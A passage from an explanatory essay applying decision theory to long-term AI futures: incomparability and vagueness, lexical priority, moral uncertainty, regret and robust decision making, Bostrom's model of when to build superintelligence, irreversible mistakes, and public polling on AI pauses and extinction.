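The conclusion follows because, if the two careers were equally good, anything better than one would also be better than the other. The benevolent dictator and the egalitarian utopia might likewise not be equally good, even if neither is better. A slightly better cold remedy would improve life under the dictator, but someone who had found neither future better would hardly think that the remedy made the dictator's future better than the utopia.

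One objection is that one of the careers is better, or they are exactly equal, and we just don't know which. Chang answers with an example in which ignorance seems unlikely. A person tastes a cup of coffee and a cup of tea, and neither tastes better to them. A slightly more fragrant cup of the same tea would taste better than the first tea, but not better than the coffee. It's hard to see what fact about their own taste they could be missing. A sceptic could accept this and still insist that there are hidden facts about careers, or about the value of civilisations.

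Most philosophers call two things incomparable if neither is better and they are not equally good. Chang thinks some of these pairs can still be compared. Suppose Mozart and Michelangelo are such a pair when it comes to creativity. Imagine a series of sculptors, each slightly less creative than the last in a single respect, from Michelangelo down to a hopeless one she calls Talentlessi. Mozart is clearly more creative than Talentlessi, so those two are comparable. Chang argues that one small step can't turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one. If so, Mozart is comparable to every sculptor in the series, including Michelangelo. Since neither of them is more creative and they aren't equally creative, a fourth relation must hold between them, which Chang calls being "on a par".

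She limits the argument to cases in which people can balance one consideration against another. If someone refuses to balance safety against self-government, and calls one future better only if it is at least as good on both and better on one, a small change in one score can decide the comparison. A future that scores 10 on safety and 9 on self-government is incomparable with one that scores 9 and 10, but raising the second future's safety score to 10 makes it better than the first.

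#### The reply that the comparison is only vague

The series of sculptors resembles an old puzzle about a heap of sand. Taking away one grain never seems to turn a heap into something else, yet a single grain is not a heap. The usual explanation is that "heap" is vague, and "better" may be vague in the same way. Broome argues that such vagueness fully explains hard comparisons in *Incommensurateness Is Vagueness*. He treats a vague word as having several precise meanings, which he calls sharpenings. A statement is definitely true only if it is true under all of them.

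Sets of weights can serve as sharpenings. Suppose that any weight from 30% to 50% for self-government is reasonable, with the rest split equally between safety and welfare. At 30%, the benevolent dictator scores 6.95 and the egalitarian utopia scores 6.2. At 50%, the dictator scores 5.25 and the utopia scores 7. So neither is definitely better than the other, but both are definitely better than 1984.

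The example also reproduces the small-improvement pattern. Raising the utopia's welfare score from 8 to 8.1 makes it better than before on every set of weights, but still not definitely better than the dictator. On this account, however, the first premise of Chang's argument is not definitely true, because each set of weights from 30% to 50% makes one future better than the other, except for a single set that makes them equal.

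Broome adds that the case for an option seems to get steadily stronger as the option improves. Vagueness can explain this. If the utopia's safety score rises from 2 to 4, it beats the dictator when self-government has a weight above about 30%, rather than 36%, so more of the sharpenings favour it. If there is instead a zone where it is definitely true that neither option is better, it is harder to explain why improving an option within that zone makes any difference.

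Broome once relied on a stronger argument, the "collapsing principle", which holds that if X is definitely not better than Y, but it isn't definite that Y is not better than X, then Y is definitely better. He now accepts a counterexample from the philosopher Luke Elson. When planning a holiday, Elson prefers any large country to any country that isn't large, and otherwise doesn't care about size. China is large, Ireland isn't, and France is a borderline case. The principle implies that France is definitely better than Ireland, and so definitely large. But it also implies that China is definitely better than France, and so France is definitely not large. In *Incommensurability as Vagueness*, Elson still argues, without using the principle, that vagueness explains most of what is puzzling about hard comparisons.

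Chang answers that people can settle borderline cases by stipulation. Once they decide how few hairs make a man bald, nothing important is left to find out. But if an official stipulated that the dictator was better than the utopia, most people would think the real question was still open. The argument fits how hard choices feel, though it's weaker evidence about what makes them hard. A vague question, such as when a fetus becomes a person, can also matter a great deal.

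In *The case for comparability*, Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2022) argue from the logic of words such as "better" and "taller" that no two things are incomparable in the usual sense, provided the word has the same meaning for both. That would rule out parity too. One set of their arguments assumes that anything good is better than anything that isn't good. If so, someone who considers the dictator and the utopia incomparable has to say that both are good or that neither is. Risberg and Carlsson (2024), in *In defense of value incomparability*, defend the possibility of incomparability against these arguments.

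An analyst can draw up a table without settling this dispute. Whether two futures are on a par, incomparable or only vaguely ranked, the table should show a partial ranking, with 1984 below the other three and no order between the dictator and the utopia. Someone who acts on a partial ranking can still make a series of exchanges that leaves them worse off. They might see no reason not to exchange the improved dictator (the one with the cold remedy) for the utopia, and later no reason not to exchange the utopia for the original dictator, which is definitely worse than what they started with. They can avoid this by remembering what they have already given up.

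### Putting one criterion first

Someone who thinks no gain in welfare could make up for a loss of self-government can give self-government lexical priority instead of a weight. The other criteria then count only when two futures tie on self-government. In the example, the egalitarian utopia comes first with 9 and the Gatekeeper second with 5. The dictator and 1984 tie at 1, and the dictator ranks above 1984 because its welfare score is higher. Rawls gave basic liberties this kind of priority over economic gains.

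People who believe that no benefit can make up for certain costs have reason to favor lexical priority, because any ordinary weight implies that a large enough benefit could. Unlike a minimum requirement, lexical priority can also rank futures that are all unacceptable.

The drawback of giving one criterion absolute priority is that tiny differences on it decide everything. A future that scores 9.01 for self-government and 0 for safety and welfare would beat one that scores 9 for self-government and 10 for the other two. Uncertainty makes this problem worse. If a policy lowers the chance of tyranny by one in a billion, a person who gives absolute priority to avoiding tyranny must prefer it, even if it leaves everyone poor and ill. Almost every policy changes the chance of tyranny a little, so the lower criteria would hardly ever matter.

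Ignoring small differences can make the ranking circular, with A above B, B above C, and C above A. Suppose a person ignores any difference in self-government of less than 1 point and chooses between those options on welfare instead.

| Future | Self-government | Welfare |
|---|---|---|
| P | 9.0 | 2 |
| Q | 8.4 | 5 |
| R | 7.8 | 8 |

A rule that compares futures on self-government first, and on welfare only when their self-government scores are close enough to ignore, can rank three futures in a circle. Future Q ranks above P because their self-government scores are close and Q has higher welfare. R ranks above Q for the same reason. But P ranks above R because its self-government score is 1.2 points higher. Majority votes can produce similar circles.

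A better solution is to give self-government priority only up to a threshold. If the threshold is 5, any future that reaches it beats any that doesn't, and the analyst ranks those that do by total score. The utopia and the Gatekeeper both reach it, and the utopia wins by 19 to 17. This keeps most of what people want from lexical priority, but the difference between 4.99 and 5 can still outweigh everything else.

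When scores are whole numbers from 0 to 10, weights can reproduce lexical priority exactly. If self-government has a weight of 121, welfare 11 and safety 1, then welfare and safety together can add at most 10 × 11 + 10 × 1 = 120 to a future's total, which is less than a single point of self-government adds. Someone who finds the weight of 121 absurd once they see it has a reason to doubt that they really want lexical priority.

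### Doubt about the weights

Many people aren't sure which weights are right. Suppose someone is 60% confident that all three criteria should count equally, and 40% confident in weights of 0.2 for safety, 0.3 for welfare and 0.5 for self-government. Acting only on the more likely view would mean choosing the benevolent dictator, and would ignore how far apart the options score on each view. The dictator scores slightly higher than the egalitarian utopia on the first view (6.67 to 6.33), but much lower on the second (5.3 to 7.3).

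One way to take the stakes into account is to maximise expected choiceworthiness. Choiceworthiness is how strongly a moral view supports an option. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are a person's confidence in two views, and *C*₁(A) and *C*₂(A) are the choiceworthiness of option A on each, then

expected choiceworthiness of A = *p*₁ × *C*₁(A) + *p*₂ × *C*₂(A).

In the example, the utopia scores 0.6 × 6.33 + 0.4 × 7.3 = 6.72 and the dictator scores 6.12. The dictator scores higher only if a person is more than about 86% confident in equal weights. When the views differ only in their weights, this method gives the same result as averaging the weights, which here are 0.28, 0.32 and 0.40.

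The calculation assumes that a point is worth the same on both views, which is plausible here because both use the same scores and their weights add up to 1. Moorhouse and MacAskill reject that assumption for views that disagree about how much value a world can contain. Lexical views are also a problem, because if a view treats self-government as infinitely more important than everything else, even 1% confidence in it would decide the result.

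Bostrom suggested a different method, the moral parliament. A person imagines a parliament in which each moral view has delegates in proportion to the person's confidence in it. The delegates bargain and then vote. A majority that could always outvote the other delegates would have no reason to bargain, so Bostrom has the delegates act as if each option's chance of winning were equal to its share of the votes, even though the option with the most votes actually wins.

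Suppose the 60 delegates for equal weights plan to vote for the dictator and the other 40 for the utopia. If the delegates expect a lottery with those odds, the larger group values it at 0.6 × 6.67 + 0.4 × 6.33 = 6.53. Accepting the utopia would give that group 6.33, a loss of 0.2. The smaller group values the lottery at 6.1 and would gain 1.2 from the utopia, so it might win the larger group's support by conceding on another issue.

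Delegates in a moral parliament only have to compare options on their own view, so the parliament doesn't need a common unit. A lexical view can't dominate the result either, because it gets no more delegates than a person's confidence in it justifies. But the result depends on which issues are up for negotiation and how the delegates bargain, and there are no agreed rules for either. Expected choiceworthiness is much easier to calculate, but it relies on a common scale, and any errors in that scale can make the answer wrong.

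### Which weights would change the winner

An analyst can also leave the weights open and report where the winner changes. If safety and welfare have the same weight, the benevolent dictator wins when self-government's weight is below 36%, and the egalitarian utopia wins above that. Weighting all three equally gives self-government 33%, just below the threshold. The Gatekeeper can come first in a weighted sum only if welfare's weight is below 8%. So someone who cares even moderately about welfare, and is willing to add up the scores, can rule out the Gatekeeper without choosing exact weights.

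The Department for Communities and Local Government has found that changing the weights often makes little difference, because options that do well on one criterion tend to do well on others. Weights may matter more when comparing long-term futures. In the example, the safest future has the least self-government and the least safe one has the most, and Yampolskiy would expect that pattern in any table that includes superintelligence.

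The scores need checking as well as the weights. *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases* has an example in which raising one weight from 50% to 60%, and lowering two others, moves option C from second place to first, ahead of option A by 83 to 82.5. But option C scores 40 on the first criterion in one table and 80 in the next, with no explanation. With a score of 40, it would have lost by 75 to 82.5, and the new weights wouldn't have changed the winner.

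Ranking options individually can mislead people who want to keep several open. Analysts once ranked five sites for nuclear waste in the United States, and the government chose the first, third and fifth for further study. Opponents of that choice filed 46 lawsuits. Keeney then looked for the best combination of three sites, since there was little point in studying two very similar ones at once. The best combination didn't have to be the top three, but the one he found still excluded the fifth-place site. People who want to keep several long-term futures possible also need to compare combinations, because two futures that depend on the same untested way of controlling AI could both become impossible if it failed.

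If people dislike the option that scores highest, a criterion may be missing. In the manual's main example, an imaginary family, the Joneses, score seven toasters on price and five other criteria. A Tefal comes first with 70 points and a Kenwood second with 61. When the Joneses go to look at the toasters, they find that the Tefal is too long for their small kitchen, which the magazine that supplied their data couldn't have told them, so they buy the Kenwood. Similarly, a reader who objects to the egalitarian utopia even when it comes first may be thinking of the robots, and could add a criterion for how each future treats minds that aren't human.

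## Choosing when the odds are unknown

Someone who has settled on the egalitarian utopia as the best future on the list still has to pick a policy, and where that policy leads depends on facts nobody knows yet. To compare policies, an analyst can draw up a new table with a row for each policy and a column for each circumstance, meaning something that affects the result but the people choosing can't control. Each cell gives the value of the future that would follow from that policy in that circumstance.

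Suppose a government has to decide whether to build superintelligence soon, delay it or ban it, and doesn't know whether AI is easy or hard to make safe. The table uses invented values, where 0 means extinction and higher numbers mean better futures.

| Policy | AI is easy to make safe | AI is hard to make safe | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build soon | 90 | 0 | 50 |
| Delay | 75 | 50 | 15 |
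| Ban | 30 | 30 | 60 |

Delay is better than the ban whether AI is easy or hard to make safe, because even delay's worst result is better than the ban's 30. The odds therefore don't affect that comparison. They do affect the choice between building and delaying, because building is better by 15 if AI is easy to make safe and worse by 50 if it is hard.

### Three rules for choosing

One rule is to choose the policy with the highest expected value. If *p* is the chance that AI is easy to make safe, the expected values are

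build soon: 90*p*

delay: 75*p* + 50(1 − *p*) = 50 + 25*p*.

Building is better only if 65*p* > 50, so *p* must be above about 77%. Two people who put the chance at 20% and 70% disagree strongly about AI, but both should delay. The rule assumes that people can give each circumstance a probability and that the sizes of the gaps between values are meaningful.

A person who distrusts all such probabilities could choose the policy with the best worst case, which is again delay, at 50. This rule only requires people to rank the results, but it ignores everything except each policy's worst result. It would favour delay even over a policy that yielded 100 in one circumstance and 49 in the other.

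The statistician L. J. Savage described another rule for people who are vague about the odds, which is to make the largest possible regret as small as possible. Regret is the gap between what a choice yields and what the best choice would have yielded in the same circumstance:

regret of policy *A* in circumstance *c* = best value available in *c* − value of *A* in *c*.

Building has a regret of 50 if AI is hard to make safe, because delay would have yielded 50 instead of 0. Delay's largest regret is 15, so the rule favours delay. This rule counts a missed gain the same as a loss of equal size. It also favours delay however confident people are that AI is easy to make safe. At 99% confidence, building would have an expected value of about 89 and delay about 75.

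The three rules can disagree if the values change. Suppose delay achieves so little that it yields only 10 if AI is hard to make safe. The ban then has the best worst case, but delay still has the smallest maximum regret, at 20. On expected value, the ban is best if *p* is below 31%, building is best if *p* is above 40%, and delay is best in between. Someone who thinks unsafe superintelligence would be far worse than extinction might instead change building's 0 to −100. With the other values as in the table, building would then have the highest expected value only if *p* were above 91%.

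Regret also depends on which policies are in the table. Suppose someone adds a reckless race that would yield 130 if AI is easy to make safe and −100 if it is hard. The race has a maximum regret of 150, so nobody using this rule would choose it. But it raises the best value in the first column to 130, which increases delay's largest regret to 55. Building's stays at 50, so building now beats delay. Deleting the 1984 future caused a similar reversal in the weighted scores, but adjusting the weights could fix that one.

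### Looking for futures in which a policy fails

People who disagree about the odds in a table like this are unlikely to agree soon. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to break down the arguments about AI that guests made on Lex Fridman's podcast. They paired optimistic conclusions about existential risk with pessimistic ones and found that the two contradicted each other in 82% of pairs. The two sides rarely disagreed about present facts. Yampolskiy and the AI researcher Yann LeCun, for example, both regard human extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about which column we are in because they differ on how fast AI will advance and whether people could recover from a failure.

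Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, developed a method for such cases at RAND, an American policy research institute. They call uncertainty "deep" when analysts don't know, or the people deciding can't agree on, how a system works, how likely its possible states are, or how to value the results. Their method, robust decision making, replaces the two columns with thousands of simulated futures:

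1. Choose the policies, the uncertain facts and the measures of success, and build a computer model that connects them.
2. Run each policy in many futures and calculate its regret in each.
3. Take the most promising policy and search for futures in which its regret is high.
4. Redesign the policy to cope with those futures, and search again.
5. When no redesign helps, work out how likely the remaining failures would have to be before another policy became the better bet.

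A policy is robust if it does reasonably well compared with the alternatives in a wide range of futures and by the standards of people with different values. It need not be the best policy in any of those futures.

Lempert and colleagues tried the method on economic growth and the environment in the 21st century. Their model divided the world into a rich North and a poor South. The policies sped up "decoupling", the yearly fall in pollution per unit of economic output. They judged the results by four measures of success, which represented different values. Two measures covered only the North, and two covered the whole world. One measure in each pair gave weight to the environment.

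The study first tested 16 fixed policies, which added 0, 1, 2 or 4 percentage points in each region to the decoupling rate, the rate at which pollution per unit of economic output falls. Each policy failed badly on at least one measure in a wide range of futures. Adding one point in both regions was too little if the economy grew much faster than pollution per unit of output fell. A crash effort of two points in the North and four in the South was wasteful in futures where the problem would have largely gone away without it.

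The one-point policy had looked good in three well-known scenarios from another research group, and had turned a grim one, Barbarization, into a fairly ordinary future. But the policy failed under slightly different assumptions about growth and decoupling, so an analyst who had tested it only on those three scenarios would have trusted it too much.

The next policies set targets and adjusted effort each year to meet them. One allowed no increase in emissions intensity in either region after 2010. It did well until a computer search found a future in which cutting pollution in the South cost about ten times as much as in the past. In that future, sticking to the target made the Southern economy collapse. On the measure covering the whole world and its environment, this policy scored −7% and the best alternative scored 6%, so its regret, the gap between the two, was 13 points.

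Lempert and colleagues added a safety valve that relaxed the target whenever the yearly cost exceeded 1% of a region's output. This policy had high regret in only 51 of 2,278 simulated futures. In the worst of them, pollution grew unchecked and epidemics repeatedly devastated the South. Even the best available policy did badly in that future, so the poor outcome was partly due to the conditions there.

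The last step was to ask how likely those 51 futures would have to be to justify giving up the safety valve. The answer was that each would have to be nearly ten times as likely as each of the other 2,227. At exactly ten times, their combined probability would be

(51 × 10) / (51 × 10 + 2,227) ≈ 19%.

People who can't agree on the probability of any particular future may still agree on whether this figure is too high. The 77% threshold in the smaller example can be used in the same way. The study was a demonstration with a simple model, and it makes no recommendations about environmental policy.

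Mogensen and Thorstad (2022), in *Tough enough?*, raise two doubts about choosing whatever does well enough across many futures. First, the idea may be attractive only because people implicitly assume some probabilities, which deep uncertainty is supposed to rule out. Second, it is unclear why anyone should settle for "well enough" when they could optimise and still give weight to robustness. The RAND figures show why the first doubt matters. The low failure rate, 51 in 2,278, depends on which futures the analysts sampled, and they had discarded more than half of their sample because the population figures were implausible. Both doubts matter less if robust decision making is a procedure for finding better policies rather than a criterion for which policy is right. *Institutional Decision-Making Heuristics*, from the British Society for the Philosophy of Science, discusses both readings.

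The safety valve worked because it responded to what people learned, and the same procedure can improve the choice about superintelligence. Suppose the government could run a reliable test of whether AI is easy to make safe before deciding whether to build or delay, and that testing lowered the value of the outcome by 5. Testing first would yield 85 if AI is easy to make safe and 45 if it is hard, with a largest regret of 5. It would have the highest expected value for any *p* between about 33% and 90%. The test would be worth less if it were less reliable, and nothing if developers ignored it.

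### How long to wait for superintelligence

Analysts can also vary the probabilities in a model and see how the best policy changes. Bostrom (2026) does this in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, from the standpoint of people alive now. About 170,000 people die every day, so he doesn't regard a world without superintelligence as a safe default. He compares building it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition.

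In his simplest model, the average person has 40 years left to live. If superintelligence goes well, medicine keeps everyone's yearly risk of death as low as that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that it kills everyone at once, building it immediately raises life expectancy when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

or when *x* is below about 97%. This limit depends heavily on how much longer people would live. If superintelligence raised life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, the limit would be 33%.

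Those figures compare building now with never building. If safety research lowers the risk each year, waiting may be better than either. But people keep dying during the wait, at a rate of 1/40 or 2.5% a year. Let *m*₀ be that death rate, *m*₁ the rate of 1/1,400 after a successful launch, and *r* the rate at which the risk from AI falls. Life expectancy is then highest if the launch comes when the risk has dropped to

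(*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*).

If the risk is already lower than that, waiting only costs lives. The formula gives the following waiting times.

| Chance of disaster if launched now | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | No wait | No wait | 7 months |
| 20% | No wait | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | No wait | 9 years | 3.9 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 14 years | 4.6 years |

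Very slow progress favours an early launch because waiting achieves little. In the model, people launch at a risk of 69% when progress is 1% a year, 19% when it is 10%, and 3% when it is 50%.

Bostrom then gives extra years less weight as a life gets longer, because few people would accept a coin toss between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying at once. This lengthens the waits, as does discounting the future by 3% a year in the basic model. The waits get shorter if life after superintelligence is much better as well as longer. Most stay below ten years unless the initial risk is very high.

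He also expects safety research to go fastest just after developers first have a system that matches human abilities, because they can then test that system directly. In that version of the model, the best plan is often to reach that point quickly and then pause for a few months or years. If tests are available, the length of the pause should depend on their results. Proposals in late 2026 to pace the development of the most advanced AI have made the timing of such pauses a practical question.

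### Whose lives count

The short waits result mainly from counting only people alive now. Even these people have different interests, since someone old or gravely ill may not survive a ten-year delay, while a healthy 20-year-old probably will. Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worst off would favour an even earlier launch.

Including future generations has the opposite effect. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* describes and disputes an older argument by Bostrom that settling space could eventually allow far more than 10²³ human lives. With 10²³ lives at stake, cutting the risk of extinction by one in ten trillion would save 10 billion lives in expectation, which is more than the number of people alive today.

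Waiting is risky on this view too, because something else could destroy civilisation in the meantime. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) weighs that background risk against the risk from launching. The calculation has nearly the same form as Bostrom's, but it measures the harm of waiting by the chance that civilisation ends, whereas Bostrom uses the rate at which individuals die. Suppose civilisation faces a background risk of 0.1% a year, the initial risk from AI is 20%, and safety research cuts it by 10% a year. The best time to launch is then after about 29 years, when the risk from AI has fallen below 1%. With the same assumptions about AI, the best time in Bostrom's model is after eight months, when the risk is still 19%, and the only reason for the difference is whose lives are counted.

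Bostrom acknowledges this limit and says his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Häggström still objects that Bostrom chose to publish the calculation that favours haste and to leave future generations for later work. He also thinks most people wouldn't accept even a 1% risk of everyone dying for a chance of living to 1,000. He would want a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone took such a risk, whereas Bostrom's paper doesn't discuss consent.

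A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* feared that people would quote the paper as a general case for speeding up. Bostrom replied that he wouldn't defend its standpoint as the correct one, but that it might deserve a place in a moral parliament.

An average also doesn't show how the years are distributed. Bostrom notes that the risk in his model can stand for the expected share of people who die. If superintelligence were certain to kill 97% of people and let the other 3% live for 1,400 years, average life expectancy would be 42 years, slightly above today's 40, but hardly anyone would call that an improvement. Bostrom's later models, in which each extra year counts for less, make this outcome look worse, but they don't account for whether the 97% agreed to it.

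### Mistakes that nobody can undo

People can correct some mistakes later but not others, and a table that scores only a policy's first results does not show this difference. Suppose a bold policy has a 90% chance of creating a society worth 100 units a century and a 10% chance of creating a permanent tyranny worth nothing. A cautious policy yields 70 units in the first century, during which people learn enough to reach 100 in every later century.

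| Policy | Expected value, first century | Expected value, ten centuries |
|---|---|---|
| Bold, tyranny is permanent | 90 | 900 |
| Bold, tyranny ends after a century | 90 | 990 |
| Cautious | 70 | 970 |

The bold policy has the better average in the first century whether or not the tyranny lasts. Over ten centuries, it is better only if people can get rid of the tyranny. Caution loses 30 units once, while a permanent tyranny loses 100 units in every century that follows, so caution is better over that period if the chance of permanent tyranny is above 3%. Over a longer future, an even smaller chance would be enough.

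This is the reason to accept some loss to keep options open, as supporters of the long reflection want to do. But the cautious policy does better only because the society eventually moves on from 70. If it stayed there, the total would be 700, less than the bold policy yields even with its risk of permanent tyranny.

A delay can keep being extended in the same way. Each time the launch date arrives, people may prefer to wait a bit longer, which Bostrom compares to a swimmer who keeps putting off getting into cold water. The people in charge may always be young and healthy enough to gain from another few decades of safety research, even though their predecessors also chose to wait.

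In the earlier example, suppose there is a chance *d* that a delay turns into a permanent ban, worth 30. Delay is then better than building only if

(1 − *d*)(50 + 25*p*) + 30*d* > 90*p*.

If *p* is 50%, delay is still better as long as *d* is below about 54%. But for someone who thinks *p* is 70%, building is better if the chance of getting stuck is above 12%.

A rule against taking any chance of irreversible harm wouldn't help, because it would forbid all three policies. Building superintelligence might cause extinction, and a delay or a ban might become permanent. At today's rate, about 62 million people would die during each year of waiting, and superintelligence might have saved some of them. People could use the rule only if they compared how likely each irreversible harm is and how much it would destroy.

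The risk that a pause in development becomes permanent depends on who imposes it. If the leading developer uses its lead to take extra precautions, the pause ends when a competitor catches up, which is why Bostrom likes this kind of pause, but current leads are only a few months long. A government moratorium could last longer, and might push the work into military programmes or other countries. A worldwide prohibition with strict inspections would prevent that, but development could not continue anywhere if the prohibition outlived its purpose, and the inspectors might become the core of a global tyranny. Bostrom suggests that rival countries could instead suspend large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors check that their biggest data centres are idle. Such a pause is less likely to become permanent, though it may end before anyone knows how to make the next system safe.

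## What people choose when shown the options

If most people agreed on which costs are worst, a government could choose from an outcome table by following the majority. The best-known attempt to find out whether they do is the survey Tegmark published alongside his book. It asked people whether they wanted superintelligence, who should control it, and which of his twelve futures they preferred. The Future of Life Institute published charts of the answers, which came from 14,866 people at the latest count.

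Those people chose to take part, so the charts can't show what the public wants. A random sample of that size would be accurate to within about 0.8 percentage points, but volunteers may differ from everyone else. Suppose that 30% of the public wants superintelligence, and that those who want it are three times as likely to take the survey. The share of answers in favour would then be

(0.3 × 3) / (0.3 × 3 + 0.7) ≈ 56%,

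however many people answered.

The descriptions may also have influenced the choices. The survey page links to Conn's one-line summaries, in which the AIs of the Descendants future give humans "a graceful exit" and the humans in the zoo "lament their fate". Conn compares Reversion to the life of the Amish and doesn't mention the pandemic that first kills most people. Someone who preferred Reversion to 1984 after reading the summaries might well change their mind after reading the book's descriptions.

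### How bad people think extinction is

Most people think human extinction would be bad. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) surveyed two American samples and a Chinese one about extinction within the next 100 years. Between 66% and 70% of each sample called it bad, 7% to 9% called it good, and the rest said it was neither.

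It is harder to find out how bad people think human extinction is compared with other catastrophes. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) adapted a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit. Participants ranked three outcomes from best to worst: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everyone. Those who ranked them in that order then said whether the gap was greater between the first and second outcomes or between the second and third. Someone who counts deaths should choose the first gap, which contains four times as many. Someone who cares mainly about humanity's future should choose the second, because humanity can recover from losing 80% of the population but not from extinction. Schubert and colleagues say that those who chose the second gap find extinction "uniquely bad".

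Researchers randomly assigned 1,251 British participants to five versions of the question, and repeated the experiment with 855 Americans. In one version, the victims were zebras. In another, the catastrophe left people unable to have children instead of killing them. In a third, the researchers asked participants to remember the long-term consequences. In the last, they told participants that humanity would reach a future without war, crime or depression as long as it did not go extinct, even if 80% of people died first.

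| Version | British participants who found extinction uniquely bad | American participants |
|---|---|---|
| No extra information | 23% | 19% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% |
| Sterilisation | 47% | 29% |
| Reminder of the long term | 50% | 39% |
| Very good future | 77% | 67% |

Oxford students answered similarly, with 37% choosing the second gap when given no extra information and 77% when told the future would be very good. Among people who regarded reducing existential risk as the most important cause, the figures were 86% and 95%, though that sample had only 71 people.

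Schubert and colleagues conclude that people tend to think about the immediate victims and overlook the long term. Participants who did better on a test of reflective thinking were also more likely to find extinction uniquely bad, which suggests that more people might agree if they thought about it longer. But participants who are reminded to consider the long term may also guess which answer the researchers expect, and a reminder to consider the victims' pain might have pushed them the other way. None of the five versions described a future worse than today's.

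Forgetting doesn't explain all of the disagreement. The participants asked about a very good future had just read what extinction would destroy, and about a quarter of the British and a third of the Americans still thought the first 80% of deaths made the bigger difference. They may care more about people who are alive now. On Ord's model, which adds up value over the whole future, they would be badly mistaken.

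### One at a time or side by side

People can also judge an option differently when they see it next to others. In a 1996 experiment, the psychologist Christopher Hsee asked people what they would pay for two second-hand music dictionaries. One had 10,000 entries and looked like new, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. People who saw only one of them offered more for the intact dictionary, $24 against $20. People who saw both offered more for the torn one, $27 against $19. Hsee argued that few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot without something to compare it with, whereas anyone can see that a torn cover is a defect.

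An outcome table shows futures side by side, which may give more weight to features that are hard to judge alone. Whether a civilisation lasts one million years or ten million means little by itself, but the difference is obvious in a table. A device that can execute its wearer is alarming with or without a comparison. People who will live in only one future may never notice some of the differences that decided the choice. But people who judge futures one at a time can easily miss how much is at stake, so neither method is clearly right.

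Coleman and colleagues have evidence of a similar effect for extinction. When they asked Americans about extinction risk on its own, 63% agreed that reducing it should be "the very highest priority" of governments and society. When a different sample of Americans ranked it among eight issues, it came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. This isn't a clean test of Hsee's effect, because the two samples answered almost two years apart and agreeing with a statement is easier than ranking issues.

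The average also doesn't show how much people disagreed about extinction. The standard deviation of the ranks they gave it was 2.73, compared with about 2.3 if everyone had picked a rank from 1 to 8 at random. Many people must therefore have ranked extinction near the top or bottom, and "sixth" doesn't describe either group well.

Reasoning with participants didn't change their priorities. Some of them first considered a risk to a city of a million people. They then thought preventing extinction should come first at a lower probability, a median of 9.5% instead of 20%, but they were no more willing to put it ahead of healthcare or education. A short course in calculating expected value didn't change those choices either. So a description of the future can change how bad extinction seems, but it may not change what people want a government to do.

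### What the alternative is

Recent polls mostly ask about AI policies, and the results depend heavily on which policies people can choose from. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) surveyed 2,000 American adults, giving them a brief description of superhuman AI and asking when it should be developed. Only 5% wanted it developed as quickly as possible, while 64% wanted it either delayed until it was proven safe and controllable or never developed.

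The 64% includes people who want very different futures. Someone who would build superintelligence once it is safe might hope for the protector god, while someone who would never build it has to choose among futures such as the egalitarian utopia and 1984. The institute reports these two positions separately for AI that matches human experts, where 40% wanted to wait for proof of safety and 17% wanted nobody ever to build it. A majority can therefore favor caution even if no single future has majority support.

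Four poll questions from 2026 show how much people's choices depend on the alternative offered. Two come from *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a survey of 1,007 likely voters by the AI Policy Institute, which favours stronger oversight. The third comes from a Politico poll, which Common Dreams reported in *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*. The fourth, about a bill in Congress, comes from the polling firm Data for Progress, and Common Dreams reported the results in *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*.

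| What Americans could choose between | For the ban or pause | For the alternative |
|---|---|---|
| A ban on more powerful AI, or no regulation | 63% | 17% |
| The same ban, or mandatory safety standards | 21% | 66% |
| A pause in development, or continued development | 48% | 31% |
| Supporting or opposing a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence | 68% | 25% |

The answers in the two rows are consistent. A person who likes safety standards best, then a ban, then no regulation would choose the ban in the first row and reject it in the second. Unlike the buyers of Hsee's dictionaries, these voters need not have changed their opinion of any option. A campaigner could still quote the first row to show that Americans want a ban, or the second to show that they don't. The same survey found that support for banning local data centres fell from 57% to 38% when the alternative was a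 data centre with safety rules instead of one without.

When pollsters offer a middle option, many people take it. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports a poll in which 2,051 adults could choose to slow AI down as well as to stop it, and very few wanted to stop it completely. Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global* describes the Politico poll, which had no middle option. People in six countries chose between pausing AI because it is already good enough and continuing for the sake of significant benefits. Support for the pause ranged from 45% in Germany to 51% in Britain.

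The scale of possible answers matters too. In the Politico poll, 63% of Americans saw at least a "moderate" risk that AI could destroy humanity. In a poll described in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, 33% saw a "high risk" of extinction from AI. The same public could produce both results. But when GovAI, a research centre, asked 2,000 people in 2018 whether society should manage the technology carefully, changing the wording to mention AI, robots or both made no measurable difference.

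Some findings are consistent across pollsters and questions. In an Associated Press-NORC poll, 64% thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). About eight in ten thought it very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control. Requiring human control in the long term would rule out Tegmark's benevolent dictator and zookeeper futures, but leave several of his others open.

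That may be reading too much into a question about government policy. In a survey of 1,103 people in 69 countries by the Collective Intelligence Project, 36.6% agreed that AI could make better decisions for them than their elected representatives. Someone can believe that and still want the representatives to decide. A pollster would have to describe the benevolent dictator, including the executions, and ask directly whether people would accept it.

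### Better ways of asking

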